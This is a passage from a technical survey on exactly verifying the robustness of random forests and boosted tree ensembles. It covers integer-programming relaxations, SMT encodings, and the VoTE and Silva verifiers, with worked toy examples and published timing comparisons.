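The right-hand sides are the leads of class 0 over class 1 and over class 2. Both inequalities must hold for the same leaves, and so for the same person. At the optimum, t equals the smaller lead, which is the class margin and is −1 here. With C classes there are C − 1 such inequalities. A forest needs no extra trees, but for boosting, the program must contain the trees of all C classes.

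Linear programs cannot express "strictly greater than". Because the toy scores are whole numbers, the feasibility version can require both leads to be at least 1. For real-valued scores, the safe choice is to require leads of at least 0. If that program has no solution, class 0 neither wins nor ties anywhere in the region.

Untargeted questions are more awkward to encode with linear constraints than targeted ones. The condition is that at least one rival overtakes the correct class, but linear constraints must all hold together. Expressing "or" therefore takes extra binary variables or a separate program for each rival.

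### How loose the relaxation is

Over the whole input space, the relaxation of this program has a maximum of 2.5, although the true maximum is −1. It reaches 2.5 when h is 0.5 and the other three tests are 1. Half of tree 2's weight then falls on the leaf for people shorter than 200 and half on the leaf for taller people under 50. The scores are the average of [15, 6, 18] and [16, 20, 8], which is [15.5, 13, 13], so class 0 wins, although no actual person gets these scores. On average, class 0 beats class 1 because of the shorter person and class 2 because of the taller one, which is much the same mistake as in the pairwise reduction.

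Branching on h corrects this. With h = 1 the bound is −3, and with h = 0 it is −1. Both are negative, so class 0 never wins.

The relaxation compares well with other quick bounds. Each tree contributes a weighted average of its reachable leaves, so the relaxation's bound never exceeds the sum of the trees' best leaves or Veritas's starting bound, which was 13 on this question. Even the smaller of the two pairwise maxima is 8. However, the solver must solve a linear program for every subproblem, while Veritas only adds up leaf values.

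In the worst case, however, the relaxation gives no better bound than the sum of the trees' best values. An example is the ensemble built earlier from all eight clauses over three variables, in which each tree returns 1 for a true clause and −8 for a false one. Its true maximum is −1. If every test variable is 0.5, each tree can put half its weight on one satisfied leaf, half on another, and none on the falsified leaf, so the relaxation gives 8. Fixing one variable leaves the bound at 8, and fixing two lowers it to −1.

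A solver has no useful bound on such a model until it has nearly finished. With three variables it solves only seven relaxations, but the number of subproblems can double with each additional test whose outcome it must fix.

The relaxation can also be loose when we minimise the distance. For the same person, class 1 first overtakes class 2 at a distance of 25, but the relaxation gives about 4.7. The relaxed solution moves the height less than a fifth of the way to the threshold and gets the same fraction of the benefit of crossing it, whereas a real tree gives none of the benefit until the height crosses the threshold.

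Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model of 1,000 trees by training it on adversarial inputs. When they searched for the closest counterexample, branch and bound was still creating subproblems after a day on a six-core machine. They gave the solver a starting solution from a fast heuristic and reported the best solution it had after an hour. This proves that a counterexample exists at that distance but doesn't rule out a closer one.

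Chandra and colleagues recommend Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, partly because it can return its best result so far whenever the user stops it. That helps when looking for counterexamples, but a certificate depends on the bound from the relaxations, which often improves more slowly than the best result.

### What tolerances do to exactness

Integer-programming solvers usually use rounded arithmetic and accept a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a small tolerance. A solver may therefore accept a test variable of 0.00001 as 0. Suppose a model has 1,000 trees, the leaf values within each tree differ by up to 2, and every tree puts 0.00001 of its weight on a wrong leaf. The total score can then be off by 0.02. If the maximum margin is within 0.02 of zero, the solver's answer doesn't prove whether any input in the region is assigned the target class.

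Running the model exposes a false counterexample but not a false certificate. Solvers also stop once the gap between their best solution and their upper bound is small enough, and then report the solution as optimal. If the solution has a margin of −0.00001 and the upper bound is 0.00002, the region is not certified, even though the reported optimum is negative. A user should therefore require the upper bound to be below zero by more than the error the tolerances allow. This makes the method slightly incomplete, because margins very close to zero remain undecided.

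The search for the nearest counterexample must also handle strict inequalities. Someone aged 45 who wants to fall below 40 must move by more than 5, and there is no smallest number above 5. Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001 in such cases, which is about the solver's tolerance. This is negligible for many models, but Chen and colleagues measured an average exact radius of only 0.00076 on webspam, and 0.0001 is 13% of that. A region check avoids this problem because we compare the region with the thresholds before the solver starts.

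### The same question as a logical formula

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decide whether a logical formula that contains arithmetic can be true. Tree 2 becomes the following formula, where w₂ stands for the three values that the tree returns:

[Height < 200 and w₂ = (2, 3, 13)]

or [Height ≥ 200 and Age < 50 and w₂ = (3, 17, 3)]

or [Height ≥ 200 and Age ≥ 50 and w₂ = (5, 0, 0)]

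The full question joins the formulas of all three trees with "and", and adds F = w₁ + w₂ + w₃, F₀ > F₁, F₀ > F₂ and the limits of the region. This encoding allows strict inequalities, so it needs neither the guard value nor the choice between 0 and 1.

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) lists the paths this way in its tool VeriGB. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) writes each path as an "if … then" statement and joins the statements with "and". *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) nests the tests as they appear in the tree, which describes the same function as the other two versions but lets paths share their common beginnings.

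An SMT solver tries out truth values for the tests and uses arithmetic to detect contradictions. In the toy forest, it could rule out class 0 in three cases, much as Veritas did: people shorter than 200, taller people under 40, and taller people aged 40 or over. Because no other cases remain, the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

This answer certifies that the model assigns class 0 to no one in the region, provided that the formula describes the model correctly and the solver has no bugs. If there were such a person, their age, height, BMI and leaf values would make every part of the formula true. A contradictory region also makes the formula unsatisfiable, so it is worth checking first that the formula can be true without the two conditions on the scores.

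Sato and colleagues' general formula uses "and" to join the model, the negation of the required property and the permitted range of inputs. If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, no permitted input violates the property. (They write that no input satisfies it, which must be a slip.) If the solver returns a counterexample, they grow a box around it, exclude the box and run the solver again. Once the result is unsatisfiable, every violation must be inside an excluded box. An input filter can then send any input in those boxes to separate software.

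Logical formulas also make it easy to add relations between features. Devos and colleagues give the example of a category stored as several true-or-false features, of which exactly one must be true. Without this rule, the solver may return inputs that cannot occur. Integer programs can include the same rule by requiring the test variables for those features to have a fixed sum.

### Speed of the logic solvers

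Z3, the SMT solver that VeriGB uses, calculates with exact fractions, so it needs no numerical tolerances, but it slows down quickly as ensembles grow. Einziger and colleagues tested it on 200 images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by one grey level out of 256. Z3 finished every image within ten minutes when the ensemble had 20 trees of depth 10, but ran out of time on 60% of the images when it had 100 trees of that depth.

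Chandra and colleagues gave the same glitch questions to Gurobi and Z3, one feature at a time. On one model, both solvers found a glitch in each of the eight features, but Gurobi averaged 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 averaged 1,149. On ten of the 15 models, Z3 did not finish any question within the time limit. On one of these ten, which had 22 features, Gurobi found glitches in 12 features and ruled them out in the other ten, taking about 29 seconds per feature. Devos and colleagues (2024) describe SMT encodings as elegant but less relevant in practice because they are slow.

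A sensible compromise might be to run an integer-programming solver first and use the SMT solver only when the margin is near zero, although those cases may well be the hardest.

### Votes, and the claim about multiple classes

If each tree casts a single vote, we don't need arithmetic on leaf values, so a solver for plain true-or-false formulas (a SAT solver) is enough. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, encode random forests this way to find minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. They report that the method scales to forests of practical size and contrast random forests with boosted trees, which need SMT or integer programming.

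*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) gives the condition for the target class to win the vote. For each rival class k, the target's votes minus k's votes, plus a constant, must be at least 1. The constant is 1 if the target wins ties against k and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore includes the tie rule, which the margin does not specify. It also requires the conditions for all rivals to hold at once, so it expresses the targeted question exactly.

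VoTE and several encodings had already reasoned about more than two classes at once when Devos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no approach able to do so. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes an SMT formula for multiclass boosted trees with a variable for each tree's contribution and a score for each class. The formula for classifiers by Einziger and colleagues also contains all the class scores, along with a variable for the predicted class. As printed, it mistakenly compares each class with itself and joins the conditions for the different classes with "or" instead of "and".

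To run faster, VeriGB starts one thread per rival class instead of solving this joint formula, and it stops all the threads when one finds a counterexample. This method is exact for the untargeted questions in the paper.

So the 2024 statement is too broad for encodings in general, but more accurate for robustness tools, most of which worked on pairs of classes. Some of the earlier multiclass formulas were used to explain predictions, which may be why robustness researchers overlooked them.

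### Encodings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the threshold variables but encoded different questions. A glitch involves three inputs, so Chandra and colleagues make three copies of every variable in the 2016 program. Each copy has its own test and leaf constraints, and further constraints make the three inputs equal on every feature except one. The search has no starting input and covers the whole input space unless the user restricts it. In most cases, their tool handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

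Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, also use one true-or-false variable per threshold, with the same ordering rule. They count the cells of the threshold grid in which changing sensitive features, such as age or gender, can shift the output by more than a chosen amount, rather than looking for one violation. They represent each tree as an algebraic decision diagram, a graph that can share identical subtrees, and add the diagrams. Because a diagram of the whole ensemble is too cumbersome, they split the problem and estimate the total from overlapping parts. The count is within a chosen error of the true total with a chosen probability, which is a weaker guarantee than a certificate. They also describe a recent integer program that finds pairs of inputs with this kind of sensitivity and works for multiclass ensembles.

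*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses another kind of logic solver for boosted trees with true-or-false features. One of its encodings takes a given set of fixed features, finds each tree's worst possible score separately, and adds up the scores. This is the per-tree bound again, so the encoding can prove that the fixed features guarantee the prediction but can miss cases where they do.

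## Verifiers that split the region: VoTE and Silva

VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) and Silva need no outside solver. They split the region into smaller boxes along the trees' thresholds until they have decided every box or found a counterexample. Both keep the scores of all classes, so neither relies on the pairwise reduction.

### Enumeration in VoTE

The first version of VoTE, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani described in 2019, consists of a core that produces leaf combinations and a property checker that tests each one. The core starts with the region as its box and a score of zero for every class. It goes down the first tree, narrowing the box at each test. When it reaches a leaf, it adds the leaf's values to the scores and continues to the next tree with the narrowed box. If a test leaves the box empty, the core abandons that path. After the last tree, it passes the box and its scores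 to the checker. If the checker rejects them, VoTE stops and returns them as a counterexample. Otherwise the core backtracks and tries the next path.

To certify that the toy forest never predicts class 0, VoTE would check the ten boxes in the earlier table and find that another class scores higher than class 0 in each.

At each test, the core first takes the side that contains fewer points. On MNIST forests, this made robustness checks 4 to 11 times faster than always going left or always going right. A likely reason is that the original input sits in the middle of the region, so the smaller piece is usually on the far side of a threshold from it, where a misclassification is more likely. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani instead attribute the gain to VoTE discovering empty boxes earlier, but a full enumeration has to visit the same boxes in any order, so the order should matter only when VoTE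 can stop early. Their other measurements fit this, since the gain was at most a factor of 1.2 when they checked a property that always held and VoTE could never stop early.

Enumeration works best when the trees share a few features, because many combinations then contradict each other. One of the two case studies was a simulated collision detector for vehicles, with six features that run from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 for rotation speed. Checking 3,000 test inputs, each of which could change by 0.05 in every feature, took 2,520 seconds for forests of 25 trees with depth 20. After Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added 750,000 noisy examples to the training data, the same check took 53,387 seconds for a forest of the same size, probably because its branches were longer.

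MNIST images have 784 features, and two trees seldom test the same pixel. VoTE could enumerate the leaf combinations of four trees of depth 10 over the whole input space. Five such trees have up to 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave up after 72 hours. They could still check robustness around single images, but only by limiting changes to one 5 × 5 window of pixels at a time.

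### Splitting only where the bound is inconclusive

Later in 2019, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, combined the enumeration with the per-tree bounds. VoTE now bounds every class score over the current box and passes the bounds to the checker, which returns "Pass", "Fail" or "Unsure". VoTE splits the box only if the result is "Unsure", dividing it among the leaves of the next tree. When no trees are left, the scores are exact and the checker can always return "Pass" or "Fail".

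To test whether the toy forest ever predicts class 0, we can use a checker that passes a box if some rival class's lowest possible score is above class 0's highest. Over all inputs, the ranges of the three scores overlap, so the check is inconclusive. VoTE splits on tree 1, and the group aged 40 or over passes. It then splits the younger group on tree 2, at a height of 200, and both parts pass. These two splits, which Veritas also made, complete the certificate.

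The two methods differ on the modified forest, where class 0 is reachable and the group aged 40 or over is also undecided at first. Veritas searches the younger group first because its bound on the margin is 8, against 1 for the older group. VoTE finishes one group before starting the other, without comparing them. It reaches the counterexample [18, 17, 13] after three splits if it starts with the older group, and after four otherwise. Veritas needs four. In a large ensemble, though, VoTE might spend all its time in a box that contains no counterexample.

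As with Veritas, the order of the boxes makes no difference to a certificate, but VoTE's order saves memory. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) presents the method as a recursive function whose depth is at most the number of trees, so memory grows only linearly with the number of trees. The drawback is that VoTE has no upper bound on the margin to report if it runs out of time.

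One claim in the enumeration paper would make the bounds unsound for boosted trees if someone relied on it. To bound class probabilities, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani apply the softmax to all the lowest sums together and to all the highest sums together, reasoning that the softmax is monotonic. But a class's probability falls when another class's sum rises. Suppose class A's sum can be anything from 0 to 1 and class B's, independently, anything from 0 to 3. Their rule gives A's probability a lower bound of 0.50 and an upper bound of 0.12, which is an empty interval, while the true range is 0.05 to 0.73. A checker that compares the raw sums avoids this problem.

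### Abstract interpretation and Silva

Programmers have used abstract interpretation since the 1970s to prove facts about software without running it on every input. The analyser runs the program on a description of a set of inputs, such as "x is between 2 and 5". If the program computes x + 1, the result is "between 3 and 6". The result must cover every value the program could produce, but it may cover more. For x − x, the analyser gets "between −3 and 3", because the description doesn't record that both numbers are the same. Bounding the trees of an ensemble separately has the same flaw, since the bounds don't record that every tree receives the same input.

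Ranzato and Zanella (2020) apply this to tree ensembles in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Their framework allows many kinds of description, and their tool, Silva, uses boxes, which they call hyperrectangles. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) define how a box passes through a tree. At each test, the box follows the branch for the side it lies on, or both branches if the threshold cuts it, and we combine the results. Silva intersects the box with each leaf's box to find which leaves it can reach.

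Silva then adds up the lowest and highest values of the reachable leaves for each class, and drops any label whose highest score is below another label's lowest. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with four labels whose scores lie in [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third label always gets at least 5, which rules out the second and fourth, so the first and third remain. Silva drops class 0 from a box exactly when Veritas's bound on the margin is negative.

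Silva checks whether all inputs in the region get the same label as the original input x. For each box there are three cases:

- The only possible label is that of x. Silva keeps the box and doesn't split it again.
- The label of x is no longer possible. Every input in the box is a counterexample, and Silva returns the whole box.
- Other labels are possible besides that of x. Silva splits the box using the leaves of the next tree.

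For an example, take the person aged 32 with Height 175 and BMI 20 and a radius of 30, so that ages run from 2 to 62 and heights from 145 to 205. At first all three labels are possible. After splitting on tree 1, all three are still possible under 40, and labels 1 and 2 from 40 up. Tree 2 then produces five boxes:

| Age | Height | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
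| 2 to 40 | 145 to 200 | 8–15 | 6–7 | 18–30 | 2 |
| 2 to 40 | 200 to 205 | 9–16 | 20–36 | 8–9 | 1 |
| 40 to 62 | 145 to 200 | 8–15 | 22–23 | 26–38 | 2 |
| 40 to 50 | 200 to 205 | 9–16 | 36–52 | 16–17 | 1 |
| 50 to 62 | 200 to 205 | 11–18 | 19–35 | 13–14 | 1 |

The forest assigns class 2 to this person, so any of the three boxes with label 1 proves that the prediction isn't stable. Silva doesn't need to use BMI. Unlike VoTE, it applies one tree to all the undecided boxes before moving to the next. Within each round, it uses a heuristic to start with the boxes most likely to contain counterexamples.

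*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes this as stacking all the trees into a single one, with a combinatorial explosion in the number of leaves. Silva's early decisions let it avoid building the whole combined tree.

### Why the answer is exact for boxes

A threshold test splits a box into two smaller boxes that together cover exactly the original. So once Silva has split a box on every tree, each tree has only one reachable leaf in each resulting box, the score ranges shrink to single numbers, and the set of possible labels is exact. Ranzato and Zanella use this to prove that Silva's verdict is correct whether it reports that the property holds or that it fails. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) also classifies Silva and VoTE as complete for trees that test one feature at a time.

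If the region isn't a box, Silva has to enclose it in a box. A certificate for the larger box is still valid for the region, but a counterexample may lie in a corner of the box outside the region. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) criticises Silva for this, arguing that attackers limited by the max norm are not realistic. Tests that compare two features would need something other than boxes, such as octagons, which the framework allows but Silva doesn't implement.

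The pseudocode in the Silva paper has two errors. When it splits a box, it replaces the box with the full boxes of the reachable leaves, without intersecting them with the old box, so the pieces can extend beyond the region. It also never evaluates the pieces that the last tree produces. Both errors can cause false alarms but not false certificates. The program itself probably doesn't have them, because in the 2021 comparison Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that Silva and VoTE counted the same number of robust images whenever they left the same number undecided.

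### Several classes and targeted questions

VoTE can answer targeted questions exactly with a user-written checker, but its ready-made checker for robustness is untargeted.

The 2021 paper includes a case study close to the question of whether a model ever predicts a given class. ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision avoidance system that chooses among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One of its rules applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The system must then either repeat that advice or report that it is clear of conflict, so it must never give the other three pieces of advice in that region. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained 45 boosted ensembles of 200 trees with depth 10 to imitate the system's neural networks, and checked ten such rules on the models to which they applied. VoTE certified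 this rule in about ten minutes, while most of the others took about a second per model. Of the 175 checks, 168 passed and seven failed, even though the researchers had removed every training example that broke a rule.

Silva runs an untargeted check, stopping at the first box where the original label is impossible, whichever label replaces it. Its label sets would be enough for a targeted check, but the stopping rule would have to be changed. None of the five sets in the table contains class 0, so the same boxes also certify that the forest never predicts class 0 in this region. Silva is thus another exception to the 2024 statement by Devos and colleagues that existing verifiers could analyse only two classes.

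VoTE and Silva also define classifiers differently when classes tie. VoTE's definition returns one class, while Silva's returns every label that shares the top score, so a new tie counts as instability under Silva's definition. Ranzato and Zanella give an example in which an altered image of a 7 gets equal scores for 2 and 7.

(They also write that VoTE doesn't return counterexamples. According to the enumeration paper, it returns the box and scores that failed the check.)

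### What the experiments found

The next table compares the two versions of VoTE. Times are for the whole test set, which has 3,000 inputs for the collision detector and about 10,500 for MNIST. Each pixel could change by one grey level out of 256.

| Region around each input | Model | Trees | Depth | Enumeration | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, all features | Forest | 25 | 15 | 1,637 s | 2 s |
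| Collision, all features | Boosted | 25 | 15 | 576 s | 5 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 windows | Forest | 50 | 5 | 21,041 s | 91 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 windows | Forest | 75 | 10 | over 7 hours | 141 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 windows | Boosted | 75 | 10 | 689 s | 183 s |
| MNIST, whole image | Forest | 25 | 10 | not run | 12 s |
| MNIST, whole image | Forest | 50 | 10 | not run | 7,636 s |
| MNIST, whole image | Boosted | 50 | 10 | not run | 23,292 s |
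| MNIST, whole image | Either | 75 | 10 | not run | over 7 hours |

Refinement made it possible to check whole images, where every pixel can change. The forest with 50 trees of depth 10 was robust on 31.4% of the images in these checks, compared with 80.8% when only one window could change. Verification time also varied a lot between images. In one of the longer runs, a single image took 34% of the time.

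Ranzato and Zanella tested Silva on the 10,000 MNIST test images with the same perturbation. With a limit of one second per image, it decided every image for forests of 25 trees, in at most 37 seconds altogether. For forests of 50 trees with depths of 25 or 50, it left about 3% to 4% of the images undecided.

Silva was also tested on the Sensorless dataset, which has 48 features and 11 classes, with each feature allowed to change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking 10,000 inputs took up to 25 minutes for forests of 35 trees. Boosted ensembles took longer, and the largest, with 30 trees of depth 7, took almost seven hours. Most of that time went on a few inputs. Silva decided about 99% of the 10,000 inputs in under 30 seconds each, while the slowest took almost 14 minutes.

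### Two comparisons with opposite results

In 2020, Ranzato and Zanella found that Silva was faster than VoTE on most of the models. For a boosted ensemble of 100 trees with depth 10, for example, Silva took 147 seconds and VoTE took 974. But they had trained separate models for each tool and gave only Silva a time limit per image. The shares of robust images also differed by up to 3.6 percentage points. They could not explain this difference, but the separate models are an obvious possible cause.

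Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the comparison in 2021 with Ranzato and Zanella's models, the same machine and a limit of 60 seconds per image for both tools. They also converted each model from Silva's format to VoTE's and back to make sure that nothing had changed. These are some of the results for roughly 10,000 images:

| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, Silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, Silva | Memory, VoTE | Undecided, Silva | Undecided, VoTE |
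|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 | 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 | 20 |
| Forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9,591 MB | 155 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 | 68 |

VoTE was only modestly faster, but it needed far less memory on these models, including 755 times less on the forest of 75 trees. This is expected, because Silva stores all its current boxes while VoTE stores only the path it is on. Low memory use also makes it easy to check many images at once. On 32 cores, VoTE finished the forest of 75 trees in 296 seconds, although it left 11 more images undecided. Each team's comparison favoured its own tool, but the second comparison is more convincing because both tools checked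 the same models.

Silva still had memory problems in 2023, when *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* called it a state-of-the-art verifier. With 100 GB of memory, it left 168 MNIST images undecided, so the share of robust images was known only to within ±2 percentage points.

How a model was trained can affect verification time far more than the choice of tool. In VoTE's own whole-image test, VoTE took 23,292 seconds to check a boosted ensemble of 50 trees with depth 10, which was robust on 16% of the images. In Ranzato and Zanella's test, VoTE took five seconds for an ensemble of the same size, which was robust on 92.4%. The difference probably comes from the learning rate, which scales each tree's contribution. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their enumeration study and apparently kept that value for the whole-image test, while Ranzato and Zanella used the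 software's default.

### Why the Veritas paper left them out

In their 2020 preprint, Devos and colleagues say they did not compare Veritas with VoTE or Silva because these tools don't estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. They also say both tools check robustness only for a change of 1, "the easiest, most restrictive case", and that VoTE struggles with datasets that have as many features as MNIST.

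This is a fair description of the MNIST experiments, but the tools themselves aren't limited in this way. Both accept any perturbation size, so a binary search over the radius would turn their answers into distances. The remark about MNIST fits the enumeration version better than the one with refinement, which had already handled whole images for forests of 50 trees. The main gap in the evidence is that neither team tested large changes to hundreds of features at once. The ACAS Xu rules came later and cover much larger regions, but those models have only a few features.

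## What exactness costs in running time

Given enough time, exact verifiers all reach the same answers, so the choice between them depends mostly on running time. None is fast on every question. When a check takes too long, we can shrink the region, use a smaller model, wait longer, or leave the question undecided.

Shrinking the region can greatly reduce the running time, as VoTE's tests on small windows and whole images showed, but the certificates then prove much less. The number of classes also affects the running time, mainly for boosted trees, but the task usually determines that number.

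### Exact distances and lower bounds

In 2021, Devos and colleagues measured how much time we can save by giving up exact distances. For 3,900 inputs from seven datasets, they used the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to find the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. They then computed the radius that merging and Veritas could certify for the same inputs. The models were boosted ensembles with the same numbers of trees and the same depths as in the 2019 tests of merging, but with newly tuned learning rates. All three methods ran on the same type of machine, and the integer program used Gurobi. These are the average times per input, with the certified radius as a share of the exact distance:

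| Dataset | Trees | Inputs | Time, integer program | Time, merging | Time, Veritas | Radius, merging | Radius, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 80 | 500 | 37.3 s | 2.88 s | 0.51 s | 56.9% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 900 | 85.2 s | 0.25 s | 6.47 s | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| HIGGS | 300 | 100 | 2,640 s | 2.87 s | 1.45 s | 46.3% | 88.1% |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 500 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s | 0.33 s | 90.0% | 99.5% |
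| MNIST | 200 | 900 | 30.2 s | 4.26 s | 2.21 s | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| webspam | 100 | 500 | 36.2 s | 1.17 s | 1.34 s | 68.5% | 94.7% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.66 s | 0.07 s | 1.60 s | 91.7% | 95.1% |

The integer program took 114 hours in total, compared with 2.7 hours for Veritas. HIGGS accounts for about 73 of those 114 hours, although it supplied only 100 inputs. Excluding HIGGS, the integer program took about 15 times as long as Veritas. Multiplying out the table gives about 2.2 hours for merging, which makes it slightly faster than Veritas overall, but its bounds were looser on every dataset.

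The exact solver was faster than Veritas on one dataset, distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s, even though that model had the most trees. Devos and colleagues write that the reason is unclear. Part of the reason may be that the exact solver solves one integer program per input, while Veritas runs a separate search for each step of the binary search over the radius. The number of trees is a poor predictor of difficulty across models for different tasks.

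Stopping the integer program early would have saved little time, because its upper and lower bounds usually stayed far apart until just before it found the optimum. If Devos and colleagues had stopped each run when the gap between the bounds reached 20%, they would have saved 12 minutes out of the 114 hours. Veritas's answers were within 20% of the exact distance in 82% of cases.

Merging is hard to control because its running time jumps from one level to the next, with no setting in between. On ten covtype inputs, two levels of merging took 0.43 seconds on average, three levels took 11 seconds, and four levels exceeded the 8 GiB memory limit.

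The figures for Veritas are proven lower bounds on the distance. Suppose the true distance for a HIGGS input is 0.00183, the average, and Veritas certifies 88.1% of it, or about 0.0016. Then no input within 0.0016 of it gets a different class. If the application requires robustness up to 0.001, the lower bound proves this as conclusively as the exact distance would. If the requirement is 0.0017, the model meets it, but the bound doesn't prove this. If the requirement is 0.002, the model fails, and we need a counterexample to show it.

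Average lower bounds therefore understate how robust a model is. They can also make comparisons between models misleading, since one model may have a higher average only because its bounds are tighter.

The difference in time can determine whether checking a large dataset is feasible. Devos and colleagues calculate that, at the speeds they measured on the harder datasets, finding the exact distance for 100,000 inputs would take between 11 days and almost eight years.

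*CERBO* (2026) reports a similar gap for the related task of guaranteeing recourse, which is a change that a person could make to turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. In tests on boosted trees, a specialised certifier took a median of 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds per person, while an exact program took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds. However, guaranteeing recourse means showing that a suitable change exists, which is closer to finding a counterexample than to proving that none exists.

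### The price of several classes

The 2021 comparison used bounds on one sum at a time. In 2024, Devos and colleagues timed the multiclass version of Veritas, which maximises the class margin, against the pairwise reduction on the same targeted questions. The pairwise times below add up the comparisons with all the rivals:

| Dataset | Classes | Boosted trees, margin | Boosted trees, pairwise | Forest, margin | Forest, pairwise |
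|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| img (synthetic) | 4 | 0.00 s | 0.00 s | 0.00 s | 0.00 s |
| wine | 7 | 0.16 s | 0.02 s | 0.17 s | 0.40 s |
| bean | 7 | 0.77 s | 0.00 s | 0.48 s | 0.13 s |
| mnist | 10 | 0.84 s | 0.00 s | 1.09 s | 1.13 s |
| letter | 26 | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 0.21 s |
| pendigits | 10 | 0.22 s | 0.00 s | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| sensorless | 11 | 0.36 s | 0.00 s | 0.00 s | 0.05 s |

For boosted trees, computing the margin takes longer on every dataset except the synthetic one, because the search must handle the trees of all classes. On the letter dataset, that means 520 trees, compared with 40 for each pairwise comparison.

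A forest uses the same trees for all classes, so the margin involves no more trees than a single comparison does. On letter, one search on the margin was about ten times as fast as 25 pairwise comparisons, but on bean it took almost four times as long as the pairwise comparisons. The loose bound for forests discussed earlier may be why.

The time per question also varies widely around the average. For boosted trees on bean, the standard deviation was 5.64 seconds, more than seven times the average, so a few slow questions must account for much of the total.

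A negative pairwise maximum is a valid certificate, so Devos and colleagues are too dismissive when they say the pairwise method's running time isn't meaningful because the method returns incorrect results. We could run the fast pairwise comparisons first and search on the margin only if they are inconclusive. For boosted trees, the comparisons settled between 70% and 93% of the questions on the non-synthetic datasets in almost no time. The remaining questions may be the slow ones, so it's hard to estimate from the published averages how much time this would save.

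These are the same small models as in the earlier comparison, with sizes chosen to avoid time-outs. The table therefore shows how the two approaches compare on manageable problems, but not how long a production model with hundreds of trees per class would take to certify.

### Model size and type of ensemble

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports newer measurements. The researchers trained eight kinds of ensemble on six tabular datasets, using at most 10,000 examples from each. Two were ordinary forests and ordinary boosted trees, and the other six used methods meant to make them more robust. They checked the test inputs by running the same integer program in SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core. Each method had 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification, and the researchers repeated the experiment seven times.

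The radius for each dataset was set so that about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary forest classified correctly had a counterexample within it. These radii ranged from 0.00015 on a fraud-detection dataset to 0.06 on credit data.

Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, apparently for a whole test set of up to 2,000 inputs. Much of the variation was between datasets, but even on a single dataset the slowest kind of ensemble took roughly 100 times as long as the fastest. Most kinds of forest took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees.

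In a separate experiment, the researchers varied ordinary forests from 5 to 125 trees and from depth 3 to 9. They conclude that verification time grows exponentially with both the number of trees and their depth. In their results section, they more cautiously describe the growth as either exponential or a large polynomial, and five values of each setting are not enough to tell these apart. They also searched for a new radius for each forest, so the size of the region changed along with the model. Still, using a tenth of the trees made the checks 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

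The difference between forests and boosted trees is harder to interpret. The researchers tuned each kind separately, so the models differed in depth and number of trees, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size alone. Cascioli and colleagues also found forests slower to check. On HIGGS, with 50 trees and the same radius, Veritas took 20.4 seconds to check 10,000 inputs to a boosted model and 41.8 minutes for a forest, but the forest had depth 10 and the boosted trees had depth 6.

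Boosted models are often quicker to check than random forests because their trees are usually shallower. At equal depth, they can be slower. In VoTE's whole-image test on MNIST, with 50 trees of depth 10, the boosted ensemble took three times as long as the forest.

A check can also be fast because the model isn't robust, since a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. On the fraud dataset, the median ordinary boosted model was correct and robust on only 3% of the test inputs. Low robustness doesn't explain the whole difference in checking speed between boosted models and forests, though. Ordinary forests were correct and robust on only 10% of inputs and were generally slower to check. Boosted ensembles trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method reached 78% and were still often faster to check than most forests.

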